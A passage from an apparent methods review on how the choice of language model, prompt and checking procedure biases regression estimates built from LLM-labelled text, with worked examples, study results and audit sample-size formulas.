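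The results for congressional bills vary less. The same models, except GPT-4o mini, sorted 10,000 bills by topic. Ludwig and colleagues regressed each topic on the sponsor's party, the sponsor's voting record and whether the bill began in the Senate. The table shows four of the 15 topic-regressor pairs.

| Bill topic | Regressor | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Democratic sponsor | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
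| Government operations | Democratic sponsor | −0.014 | −0.004 | 0.003 |
| Defence | Began in the Senate | −0.019 | −0.006 | −0.003 |
| Public lands and water | Began in the Senate | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.036 |

The 5th and 95th percentile estimates have opposite signs in only one of the 15 pairings, government operations and party. But the size of the estimate often varies severalfold, which can change the conclusion. For example, if half the bills have Democratic sponsors and 15 percent concern health, the standard error for the health estimate is about 0.007, so an estimate of 0.016 would be statistically significant and one of 0.003 would not.

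### What a spread between models shows

In the bill regressions the model's label is the outcome, so by Proposition 3 each estimate equals the slope that the reference values would give plus a bias. The difference between two estimates of the same slope is therefore the difference between their biases. For government operations and party, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the estimates are 0.017 apart, so at least one of those two estimates is wrong by 0.0085 or more, about twice the size of the median estimate.

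Subtraction also cancels any bias that the models share. Suppose every model classifies vaguely worded bills as government operations, and Democrats write more of those bills. All the slopes would be too high by the same amount, and the estimates would agree perfectly. A wide spread proves that some of the estimates are biased, but all of them can be wrong even when the spread is narrow, and the correct slope can lie outside the range.

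The spread isn't a probability distribution either. Ludwig and colleagues consider a case where 60 percent of the combinations give a positive relationship and 40 percent a negative one. A researcher would learn very little from this split, because the percentages depend on which models and prompts the researcher happened to try. Dropping GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old when Ludwig and colleagues ran their test, could change them.

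A researcher can also get a narrow spread by varying a choice that matters less than the ones held fixed. Messing had three models judge whether 141 chatbot answers were safe, then split the variance in the ratings by source. The choice of judge accounted for 44 percent. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5 percent, and differences in how it affected each judge accounted for another 12 percent. A researcher who used one judge and varied only the prompt would have missed most of the uncertainty.

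### News sentiment and stock returns

To measure how far the estimates are from the truth, rather than from each other, someone has to read some of the texts. Duan and Pelger did this with a larger sample from the same collection of headlines. They asked whether good news about a company in one month predicts a higher stock return in the next.

The data cover 259,970 headlines from 2009 to 2020, grouped into 107,495 stock-months (one company in one month). Four OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 mini, each labelled every headline with three prompts. A positive headline counted as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1, and the company's sentiment score was the average for the month. The regression controlled for company size, the ratio of book value to market value, past returns, industry and month.

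On average, two combinations gave a headline the same label 83 percent of the time, and the share of headlines labelled positive ranged from 26.5 to 42 percent across combinations. One of the authors then labelled 11,889 headlines by hand, covering about 5 percent of the stock-months, without seeing the models' labels.

| Labels used | Slope | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 12 combinations separately | 0.083 to 0.226 | |
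| Equal-weighted average of the 12 | 0.187 | 0.019 to 0.356 |
| Human labels only | 0.561 | −0.027 to 1.149 |
| Human and model labels combined | 0.312 | 0.010 to 0.614 |

A slope of 0.312 means that returns are 0.31 percentage points higher after a month of purely positive headlines than after a month of purely neutral ones. The combined estimate uses the hand-labelled stock-months to measure how far the models' labels distort the regression, then corrects for that distortion in the rest of the data. It also gives more weight to the combinations of model and prompt that help most. GPT-5 mini, with a prompt that told it to think like a professional investor, received the largest weight. The interval is about half as wide as the one from human labels alone.

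### Is the gap attenuation?

All 12 slopes are below the combined estimate, and Duan and Pelger attribute most of the gap to attenuation. None of the combinations was much too optimistic or pessimistic on average, with mean errors between −0.09 and 0.08. But they got between 14 and 25 percent of headlines wrong, and because sentiment is the regressor, random errors in it bias the slope toward zero.

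Labels that were 75 to 86 percent accurate could still cause substantial attenuation because the true labels don't vary much. About half the headlines are neutral, so the variance of the true labels is about 0.46. Calling a positive headline neutral is an error of 1, which is larger than the standard deviation of the true labels (0.68). The errors had a variance of about 0.15 for the most accurate combination and 0.26 for the least accurate. With these variances, the attenuation formula gives slopes of 75 and 64 percent of the true slope. The average estimate from the 12 sets of labels was close to this range, at 60 percent of the combined estimate.

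Other results in the same study don't fit this explanation well. If random mistakes were flattening the line, the more accurate combinations of model and prompt should give steeper slopes, but they gave flatter ones. The slopes averaged 0.142 for the six most accurate combinations and 0.180 for the six least accurate. The steepest slope, 0.226, came from a combination that used GPT-3.5 Turbo and got 77 percent of headlines right. The flattest, 0.083, came from one that used GPT-5 mini and got 86 percent right.

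Attenuation depends on the noise in the regressor, so it should also shrink the slope by roughly the same proportion whatever the outcome is. Duan and Pelger repeated the regression using returns from the same month as the news. The 12 slopes ranged from 2.99 to 3.44, compared with a combined estimate of 3.47, so even the lowest was only 14 percent smaller. The labelling errors could be related to same-month returns, for example if a model remembers which shares rose, which would hide some attenuation. Otherwise, attenuation explains only a small part of the gap in the next-month results.

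The rest of the gap may be due to chance. The interval around the combined estimate runs from 0.010 to 0.614 and contains all 12 of the models' slopes. The combined estimate barely moved when Duan and Pelger changed the controls, but every version used the same hand-labelled headlines, so any chance error from those headlines would affect them all. Duan and Pelger also acknowledge that one person did the labelling, years after the events.

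Stock returns are so noisy that even random labelling errors will sometimes correlate with them in a given sample, which could also explain some of the spread between combinations of model and prompt. The study is good evidence that choosing among reasonable models and prompts can change a slope by a factor of almost three, but much weaker evidence that the models' slopes are 40 percent too small.

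### How often does the conclusion change?

The largest test, whose main results Messing cites, repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. Eighteen models labelled the texts, using five to seven prompts per task. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families.

The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, first with human labels and then with each set of model labels. Each test compared how common a label was in two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that British Conservative and Labour manifestos contain different shares of right-wing economic statements.

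| Error | What happens | GPT-4o | Smallest Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | The difference is significant with the model's labels but not with human ones | 26% | 26% |
| Missed finding | The difference is significant with human labels but not with the model's | 32% | 59% |
| Wrong sign | Both differences are significant but point in opposite directions | 4% | 16% |
| Wrong size | Both are significant and point the same way, but differ in size | Off by 41% on average | Off by 77% on average |

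Statisticians call the last two Type S (sign) and Type M (magnitude) errors. The Type M figures here count effects that came out too small as well as exaggerated ones, though people often use the term only for exaggeration.

GPT-4o's overall error rate was 31 percent, the average of its rates when human labels showed no significant difference (26 percent) and when they did (36 percent). The smallest models' overall rate was about 50 percent. Larger models made fewer errors, but the gains slowed. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the rate for Llama models by 14 percentage points, and going from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by another 5.

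The smallest Llama model produced no more false findings than GPT-4o because its labels were so poor. Labels assigned at random gave false findings only 8 percent of the time, since they rarely differ between any two groups. A model has to label well enough to pick up real patterns in the text, and make errors related to the groups, to create a convincing false difference.

The 31 percent figure includes many cases in which human and model labels give almost the same estimate. For example, if human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the result counts as a false finding. False findings reached almost 70 percent for hypotheses close to the 0.05 threshold, but errors also occurred far from it. In several tasks, the models' labels led to more wrong conclusions than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors, which suggests that the models' errors were related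 to the groups.

The 31 percent figure could also be too high or too low for ordinary research. The researchers removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, which made the labelling easier than in a real project. But about half of the hypotheses compared texts that contain a keyword with texts that don't. A model may well react to the keyword itself, which would make its errors differ between the two groups more than usual. The rate also varied by task, from about 5 percent for detecting humour to over 65 percent for some models labelling political ideology or factual accuracy.

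### Choosing a prompt to get a result

If every prompt has a different bias, a researcher can try several and keep the one that gives the desired result. Suppose Democrats and Republicans sponsor the same share of health bills, so the correct slope is zero, and the reference labels would give exactly that slope in a sample of 5,000 bills. The standard error is about 0.0085. Suppose each prompt adds its own bias, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.013. Each prompt then has about a 20 percent chance of producing a significant slope, and ten prompts have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one.

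Searching across prompts is worse than ordinary searching for significance. A researcher who tests ten unrelated true null hypotheses has a 40 percent chance of at least one false finding, whatever the sample size. With prompts, as with any fixed bias, the chance of a false finding grows with the sample. With 20,000 bills, each prompt would have about a 52 percent chance of producing a significant slope, and at least one of the ten would almost certainly produce one.

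In the test of 37 tasks, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94 percent of the hypotheses that had no significant difference, and at least one hid the difference for 98 percent of those that had one. Messing reports that choosing the right combination could also reverse the sign of 68 percent of the significant effects. Even when only the seven best models were allowed, the rates were 70 percent for false findings and 68 percent for hidden ones.

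A researcher can select on the result without meaning to cheat, for example by trying five prompts, finding that four give "strange" results and keeping the fifth. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, point out that researchers aren't expected to report every prompt they tried, so readers usually can't tell whether this has happened.

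Researchers can prevent selection by publicly registering the analysis with a list of acceptable future models, then running it on the first of those models to be released. This works because nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet, but the new model can still be biased.

### Newer models

The models in these three studies are old or small by the standards of late 2026. The newest models in the headline and bill studies are GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and the newest in the test of 37 tasks is Qwen 3. More recent tests find the same kinds of problems, although some measures perform well.

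Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, compared inexpensive models from seven AI developers, chosen in November 2025. Each model scored executives' answers to analysts in 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment, climate risk and clarity. They then related each model's scores to the companies' stock returns around their earnings announcements. For sentiment and uncertainty, the choice of model did not change the estimate's sign or whether it was statistically significant, but its size varied by up to 60 percent. For some other measures, the sign and significance depended on the model.

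On average, about a third of the variation in scores reflected differences between calls that the models agreed on. Another third arose because some models gave higher scores than others to every call, a constant offset that doesn't affect the slope in a simple regression. The last third came from models reacting differently to particular calls. If those reactions are random noise, a slope based on one model would be about half as large as a slope based on what the models agree on. The slope for sentiment would shrink much less, because differences the models agreed on accounted for 74 percent of the variation in sentiment scores.

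The models disagreed even when their instructions were precise. One measure told them to count specific words, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the total number of words. The average rank correlation between models was 0.23 on this measure, compared with 0.52 across all 13 measures. The models probably counted badly, because they had no tools and the answers averaged about 3,900 words per call. Ordinary software counts perfectly. Boustanifar and Mansouri also tried newer frontier models, which disagreed less but still substantially.

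Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three frontier models rate how exposed different jobs are to AI. The highest of the models' average ratings was 3.6 times the lowest. In estimates of AI's effects on the labour market based on these ratings, the coefficients for individual workers varied by a factor of 2.4. Some of this variation could come from differences in scale, since doubling every rating halves the coefficient. But scale can't explain the county results, which were significantly negative with one set of ratings and positive but insignificant with another.

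The choice of model can also matter when the model only prepares the data. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) had open models write scripts to clean and recode survey data, then ran the same regressions on the data from the best and worst models. The data from the best model, Gemma 4 31B, reproduced every correct coefficient. The worst, Ministral 3 14B, made a recoding error that changed the coefficient of income on economic activity from −38.64 to +10.60 pounds. Its scripts ran without warnings and the data looked plausible, so the researchers found the mistakes only by comparing the cells with correct ones.

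*Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?* (Jiang, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports the most reassuring result. The study used the open model Qwen3.6 to estimate four features of Chinese workers' jobs (computer use, foreign-language use, management duties and weekly hours) from other information about the workers rather than from documents. It then compared regressions of job satisfaction on these estimates with regressions on the workers' own survey answers.

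Across 48 comparisons, the model's estimates never gave a significant coefficient with the opposite sign to the survey's. Most coefficients were smaller with the model's estimates than with the survey answers, and only 18 of the 30 that were significant with the survey answers were also significant with the model's estimates. Attenuation would produce this pattern, although the survey answers are imperfect measures too. When the model was given only each worker's occupation and basic demographics, the average correlation between its estimates and the survey answers within occupations fell from about 0.26 to 0.10.

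## What do the usual quality checks catch, and what do they miss?

The blog post *Scraping laws into a research dataset with AI agents* gives a sensible checklist for a dataset on one law in all 50 US states. Every state needs a row, and every row needs an official web address or the entry "No statute found". The agent must mark ambiguous fields "Unclear" instead of guessing. The researcher then spot-checks the addresses and compares the results with secondary sources.

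If the agent overlooks later amendments, and states with Democratic legislatures amend this law more often, the dataset could pass every item on the list, except perhaps the comparison with secondary sources, and still bias a regression on party control. The checklist tests whether the data are complete and sourced but, like most of the quick checks that researchers use, it doesn't test whether the errors are related to the regressor.

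### Rerunning the same model

Running the same model again with the same prompt measures how much its answers vary by chance. This is usually cheap; repeating the tax expenditure run, for example, would cost about another 21 dollars. But a model that makes the same mistake every time looks perfectly reliable by this test. In this invented example, two models read the budgets of four towns that each spend 30 dollars per resident on libraries.

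| Mayor | True spending | Model A, three runs | Model B, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 30 | 45, 45, 45 | 28, 33, 29 |
| Democratic | 30 | 45, 45, 45 | 31, 27, 32 |
| Republican | 30 | 30, 30, 30 | 33, 28, 29 |
| Republican | 30 | 30, 30, 30 | 27, 31, 32 |

Model A adds museum spending to the figures for the two Democratic towns on every run, which creates a false 15-dollar difference between the parties. Model B never gives the same answer twice for a town, but its averages are correct. A researcher who chose the more consistent model would choose Model A and report the false difference.

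Real models can also be much more consistent than they are accurate. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model predicted people's ratings of an experience from their written comments. Two runs gave the same score 87 percent of the time and were within one point of each other 99.9 percent of the time, but the scores matched the true ratings only about 67 percent of the time. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, argues that repeated grading makes a biased mark more precise without removing the bias. Twelve models graded school essays several times each. One or two runs were enough for a stable mark, but the models' average marks for the same Portuguese essays differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

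Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, measured how much uncertainty reruns leave out. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets as offensive or not, using 12 versions of the task with the same definitions. For example, some versions showed the model one tweet at a time and others showed six. For the share of offensive tweets, sampling alone gives a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. Including variation between reruns raises it to 1.6 points, including variation between task versions raises it to 11.1, and including variation between models raises it to 12.8. Offensiveness is subjective, so the margins would probably be smaller for dates or names.

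Asking the model for its confidence has a similar weakness. In the same study, stated confidence predicted whether a model would repeat its own label much better than it predicted whether a person would agree with that label. Asking for a confidence score also changed the labels, raising the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

A rerun can mislead even as a test of random error. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that some services store earlier answers and return them when they receive the same question again, which makes the model look more stable than it is. Reruns are still necessary with the temperature set to zero, because the company may update the model without notice.

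Reruns are a good way to detect model updates. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and average marks differed in every pair, by up to 133 points. Regrading the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, while detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. A researcher who adds to a panel every year can rerun the model on a fixed set of old documents, and doesn't need reference values for them.

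### Comparing several models

A second model can expose errors that the first one repeats, as long as the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they do, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, which covers 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In the other, which covers 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some wrong answers probably tempt people too, but shared errors still make agreement between models less useful as a check.

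More accurate models make more similar errors. In the collection of 71 models, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer on about 60 percent of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74 percent. Having the same developer adds only 2 percentage points in this collection and 7 in the other, so choosing a second model from another company helps only modestly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

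Dell and Rambachan give several reasons to expect models from different companies to make the same errors. Companies build their models in similar ways, train them on much of the same text and use similar human feedback to shape the answers. Some also train them on the output of other companies' models.

Agreement between models can be a misleading test of accuracy when they share errors. Suppose two models sort documents into four categories, and each is right 90 percent of the time. In the first column, their errors are independent. In the second, both models are wrong on 6 percent of the documents, and they choose the same wrong category in 60 percent of those cases.

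| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Both wrong with the same label | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| Models agree | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Agreed labels that are wrong | 0.4% | 4.0% |

The models agree more often in the second column, but the labels they agree on are ten times as likely to be wrong. A high agreement rate can therefore mean that the models are accurate or that they make the same mistakes, and a researcher can't tell which from the rate alone.

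With yes-or-no labels, two models that are both wrong about an item always give it the same label. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) uses 1,000 responses that experts had classified as toxic or not. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 all missed the same 14.2 percent of the toxic responses. If their errors had been independent, all three would have missed only 4.5 percent. Of the responses that all three called non-toxic, about 27 percent were toxic. These models are old, and Claude-2 on its own missed 65 percent of the toxic responses, so newer models would probably do better.

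Chen and colleagues also prove that agreement among the models alone puts no limits on the true share of toxic responses. The models might all be reacting to something unrelated to toxicity, such as the length of the response. The same pattern of answers could then occur whether none of the responses were toxic or all of them were. A researcher needs outside evidence on the models' accuracy to rule this out.

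Averaging the models' answers also helps less when their errors are correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. If three models have equally large errors with that correlation, averaging their answers reduces the error variance by 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if the errors are independent. Forecasts are an extreme case because some events can't be foreseen, but the same calculation applies to extracted data.

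Comparing models is still a good way to find cells for a person to review, but dropping the cells on which models disagree is riskier. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) had six models predict stock returns from news headlines and found that stocks with more disagreement later earned lower returns. A researcher who dropped those stocks would be selecting the sample partly by the outcome, which can bias the slope even if every remaining label is correct.

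### Quotations and second readers

Requiring a word-for-word quotation works well against invented text. Software can quickly search for the quotation in a saved copy of the source, and a person only has to look at the failures. But a wrong value can pass this check if the quotation is genuine. Afonso and colleagues give the example of an agent that quotes a constitutional provision allowing regional governments to borrow, but overlooks a later law that restricts it. An agent might also copy a number from a table without accounting for a footnote that changes its meaning.

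A quotation also doesn't show whether the agent chose a representative source. In the tax run, nearly all the sources were international organisations and official reports, and almost none came from the specialised press. That is reasonable for tax expenditures. But in a study of whether governments had carried out promised reforms, official reports would probably give too favourable a picture, especially in countries where journalists can't contradict them. The data would then be biased in favour of those countries even if every quotation were genuine. Afonso and colleagues recommend reporting what kinds of sources the agent used.

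The check is weakest when the model enters "no" but the correct answer is "yes." A company report that never mentions a lawsuit rarely has a sentence saying so, so there is usually nothing to quote for a "no." A researcher who accepts a "no" without a quotation will also accept the cases where the model missed a lawsuit.

A second model can check the first one's work by rereading the source documents, and may catch a footnote that a text search would miss. But it will tend to approve errors that it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model as the judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of more accurate ones.

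A review can therefore improve accuracy without removing much of the bias. Suppose 10 percent of cells are wrong. Half of these errors are careless slips, and half come from a vague coding rule that both models misinterpret in the same way. If the reviewer corrects 90 percent of the slips and 10 percent of the other errors, the share of wrong cells falls from 10 to 5 percent, but 90 percent of the remaining errors come from the vague rule. If those errors are related to the regressor, the bias they cause falls by only a tenth.

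### Overall accuracy

Reporting accuracy takes more work than the other checks because someone has to produce reference values. An accuracy figure also doesn't show the direction of the errors. In Yang and Wang's antibiotic simulation, two labellers were both about 94 percent accurate, but one's labels led to a large underestimate of the drug's effect and the other's led to an overestimate. A researcher with reference values can tell such cases apart by reporting the errors by group and direction.

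Correlation with human scores also fails to show whether a model marks consistently too high or too low. The twelve models that graded essays all had correlations with the human marks between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average marks differed by as much as 219 points. A constant difference in marks wouldn't bias a slope if the researcher used one model throughout, but it could if some schools' essays went to a strict model and others to a lenient one.

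### Checks for the direction of errors

Several other checks are designed to show whether the errors tend to be too high or too low. The simplest is to compare the data with a known total. If the state publishes average library spending per resident, the researcher can check whether the model's figures give the same average. If the model adds 15 dollars in Democratic towns, and half the population lives in them, the average will be 7.50 dollars too high. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average and still bias the slope, as in the donation example. Comparing totals for smaller areas, such as counties, makes such cancelling less likely.

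When the model's values are the outcome, a researcher can test for bias more directly with an external series, such as a survey of some of the same towns. The researcher subtracts the survey figure from the model's figure and regresses the difference on the mayor's party. The difference equals the model's error minus the survey's error, so if the survey's errors are unrelated to party, the slope estimates the bias in the original regression. The test still works if the survey is noisy or too low by the same amount everywhere, but it fails if the model learned the survey's figures in training and copied its errors.

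For abstract concepts, there may be no external series that measures the same thing. Dell and Rambachan suggest using theory to predict what the measure should and shouldn't be related to. For example, a measure of trust shouldn't simply reproduce income or the quality of institutions. If a prediction fails, either the measure or the theory could be wrong.

Researchers can also plant cells with known answers among the real ones. They might change the library figure in a real budget from 30 to 50 dollars and check that the model's answer rises by 20, or remove the page and see whether the model records a gap or invents a number. If they change only the mayor's party, any systematic change in the answer is an error. Planted cells take little work to check because the researcher already knows the answers. But edited documents may be easier to read than the worst real ones, and the test only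 covers the kinds of errors the researcher thought of.

*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) uses a similar idea to test whether a model's knowledge of companies affects its labels. Glasserman and Lin removed the company names from financial headlines and compared trading strategies based on the model's labels with and without the names. For the years covered by the model's training data, the strategy without names performed better. Memory of later share prices should have helped the strategy with names, so they conclude that the model's general knowledge of the companies interfered with its reading of the news.

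Another easy check is to look for patterns by language, document length or period. Afonso and colleagues recommend comparing how often the agent records gaps in different regions and languages, which requires no reference values. A difference is only a warning, because some governments do publish less. Documents that exist in two languages give a cleaner test. Canadian federal laws, for example, are in English and French, so if a model codes the two versions differently, at least one answer is usually wrong.

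Researchers can also check whether a change in the prompt affects some groups more than others. In Reiter and colleagues' study, three models labelled a larger share of tweets as hate speech when shown six at once, and four labelled a smaller share. Such a shift does not distort a comparison of two groups if it is the same in both. Researchers can test this by estimating the difference between the groups with each version of the prompt. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one is biased.

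Finally, a placebo regression uses a variable that should show no effect. Suppose every town receives a state grant of 2 dollars per resident. The researcher has the model extract the grant from the same budgets and regresses it on the mayor's party. The true slope is zero, so a clear difference between the parties must come from the model's errors. The Federal Reserve test of look-ahead bias used the same logic, since growth in one quarter shouldn't contain the next quarter's surprise.

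A placebo regression can only detect errors that affect both variables. If a model reads every grant correctly but combines libraries with museums, the placebo regression can miss the error. The placebo estimate also has to be precise. If its confidence interval runs from −3 to +3 dollars and the main estimate is 2 dollars, passing the test provides very little evidence that the main estimate is unbiased. With 20 placebo variables, about one will look significant by chance, so researchers should choose the variables in advance and report all of them.

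### Translating labels back into text

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, Hansen (2026) proposes a test for cases where human labels are unavailable or unreliable. The test assumes that if a label is correct, a model should be able to use it to write texts that resemble the original.

The model labels a passage, for example as negative, then writes 100 new negative passages with a similar topic, length and style. A separate program represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers and uses these to measure how similar the passages are. The label fails the check if the original passage resembles the new ones less than they typically resemble each other, at a 5 percent cutoff.

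Two preliminary tests guard against circular reasoning. In the first, the model writes new passages for given labels and then labels them itself, and it must recover the intended label at least 90 percent of the time. In the second, the passages it writes for different labels must differ clearly.

Hansen tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five passages about finance and economics. All five passed when the choices were positive, neutral and negative. With five levels of sentiment, two failed, because the model recovered the label "mostly negative" from only 5 to 7 percent of the passages it had written to be mostly negative. This shows, without any human labels, that the model can't use the category consistently. The test also caught the model wrongly reporting that a bank's filing discussed investments.

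Hansen then applied the test to 200 sentences from financial news. For sentences on which human readers had agreed, the test accepted 82 percent of the model's labels, and 92 percent of the labels matched the human ones. For sentences on which readers had disagreed, it accepted 68 percent, and 65 percent matched.

When people had labeled a sentence neutral and the model had labeled it positive, the test accepted the model's label about half the time. Hansen argues that the model had detected news that could affect share prices. But the same result could occur if the model applied "positive" too broadly. When told to write something positive, it would then produce mildly cheerful company news, which might resemble a neutral sentence about a company.

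Hansen acknowledges that the test would miss the error if a model reversed positive and negative both when labelling and when writing, because the two mistakes would cancel out. Hansen considers this very unlikely, which seems right for a complete reversal. A slightly wrong boundary between positive and neutral is much more likely, and the test could miss it for the same reason.

The test also rejects some sensible labels, and it doesn't work for hate speech if the model refuses to write any. It requires a label that shapes the whole passage. Changing the year in a long tax law hardly changes the text, so the test would be little use for most columns in a dataset of legal or financial facts. Even for sentiment, it tests labels one at a time, so the researcher would still have to compare failure rates between groups to look for a pattern.

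### The checks compared

| Check | Random error | Systematic error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same model | Detects errors that change between runs | Misses errors that repeat | Another run |
| Comparing several models | Detects errors that the models don't share | Misses shared errors | One run per model |
| Matching quotations | Detects invented quotations but not misreadings | Misses misreadings, omissions and slanted sources | Very little, if the sources are saved |
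| Review by a second model | Detects many slips | Misses errors that the reviewer shares | Another reading of the sources |
| Overall accuracy | Counts errors | Counts errors but not their direction | Reference values |
| Known totals | Usually misses errors, because they cancel out | Detects an overall lean | Finding a published total |
| External series | Can't separate the model's noise from the series' noise | Detects bias if the series' own errors are unrelated to the regressor | Finding and matching the series |
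| Planted cells | Detects errors if there are enough cells | Detects the kinds of error that the researcher planned for | Preparing the documents |
| Patterns by language, length or period | Usually misses errors | Gives a warning but not proof | A few tables |
| Placebo regression | Usually misses errors | Detects errors that also affect the placebo variable | Extracting another variable |
| Translating labels back into text | Detects some wrong labels | Misses a wrong definition that the model uses consistently | Many generated texts per label |

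## How should cells be sampled to reveal systematic error?

A random audit shows directly whether a model's errors are related to the variables in a regression, which most checks that take less work can't do. The researcher assigns reference values to a random sample of cells, then regresses the model's errors in those cells on the variables in the planned study.

### Regressing the errors

Ludwig and colleagues show that when the model's values are the outcome, the coefficients in this error regression estimate the bias in the planned regression. Suppose a researcher audits 200 towns, half with Democratic mayors and half with Republican ones. On average, the model's library figures are 1.20 dollars too high in the Democratic towns and 0.30 dollars too low in the Republican ones. The planned regression would then overstate the difference between the parties by about 1.50 dollars.

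That estimate has its own margin of error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 6 dollars, the 95 percent interval for the bias runs from −0.16 to 3.16 dollars. The bias isn't statistically significant, but, as with a placebo regression, researchers have to compare the whole interval with the effect in the study. A bias of 3 dollars would explain most of the difference if the study finds that Democratic towns spend 4 dollars more, but it would hardly matter if the study finds that they spend 15 dollars more.

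To work out how errors distort a regression, researchers need to know the direction of each error as well as the number of wrong cells. Suppose a yes-or-no label is wrong for 10 percent of Democratic towns and 10 percent of Republican ones. If all the errors are wrong yeses in Democratic towns and wrong noes in Republican towns, the difference between the two groups' shares of yeses is off by 20 percentage points, even though their error rates are the same.

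When the model's values are the regressor, the researcher also has to check for differential error by regressing the error on the outcome, the reference value and the controls. The coefficient on the outcome should be close to zero. For a yes-or-no label, a simpler check is to take the units whose correct label is yes and compare the average outcome of those the model labeled yes with the average for those it labeled no. Even if there is no difference, the errors can still shrink the estimated slope.

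*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) gives a real example of errors related to a regressor. Google's Perspective classifier, which detects toxic online comments, was 92 percent accurate when measured against human labels. But it was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the comment disclosed someone's race or ethnicity, though the correlation was only 0.12. Still, a regression using the classifier's labels found that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, a relationship that could not be detected with the human labels. The study also reviewed 48 papers from 2013 to 2021 that used machine learning to classify text. 85 percent of them reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for errors.

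Ludwig and colleagues also suggest using the audit to choose a model and prompt, by picking the combination with the smallest estimated bias. If the audit is small and there are many combinations, that estimate may be small by chance, so it makes sense to estimate the chosen combination's bias again on new cells.

### How many cells?

A low overall error rate can hide a large bias. Suppose a model records whether each town's library opens on Sundays, and only 1 percent of its answers are wrong. If every error is a wrong "yes" for a very small town, and such towns make up 5 percent of the rows, then the model is wrong about 20 percent of them. The estimated difference in Sunday opening between very small towns and the rest would be off by 20 percentage points.

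Even an audit that finds no errors can miss this kind of problem. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing n correct cells in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A researcher who finds no errors in 300 cells can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. But only about 15 of the 300 cells would come from very small towns. If all 15 are correct, the researcher can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate in those towns is below about 18 percent.

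Comparing the error rates of two groups, p₁ and p₂, takes more cells:

cells per group = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. It gives the test a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Error rate in one group | Error rate in the other | Cells needed per group |
|---|---|---|
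| 10% | 30% | 60 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,800 |

If all the errors are in the same direction, the difference between the error rates equals the bias in the comparison. A researcher who expects an effect of 20 percentage points therefore needs only a fairly small audit, but one who expects 2 points needs thousands of cells.

The formula doesn't include the number of rows in the dataset, so auditing a fixed percentage makes little sense. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends auditing 5 to 10 percent of the texts. For 5,000 bills, that is 250 to 500 cells, too few to distinguish 10 percent from 15 percent. For three million government documents, it is at least 150,000 cells, far more than most studies need.

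Dell and Rambachan suggest that a couple hundred careful labels are often enough for a yes-or-no variable if the model is reasonably accurate. They are considering the precision of a corrected estimate, and the number seems reasonable for that when both answers are common. But a test for bias that splits 200 cells evenly between two groups can reliably detect only a large difference in error rates, such as 10 percent versus 25 percent.

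### The remote jobs that the model missed

Farahat's LinkedIn study shows what a typical accuracy check can miss. The table compares labels from the study's small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with the employers' own labels, which come from a separate field on the site.

| | Employer marked it remote | Employer didn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labelled it remote | 2,150 | 300 | 2,450 |
| Model didn't | 2,637 | 30,531 | 33,168 |
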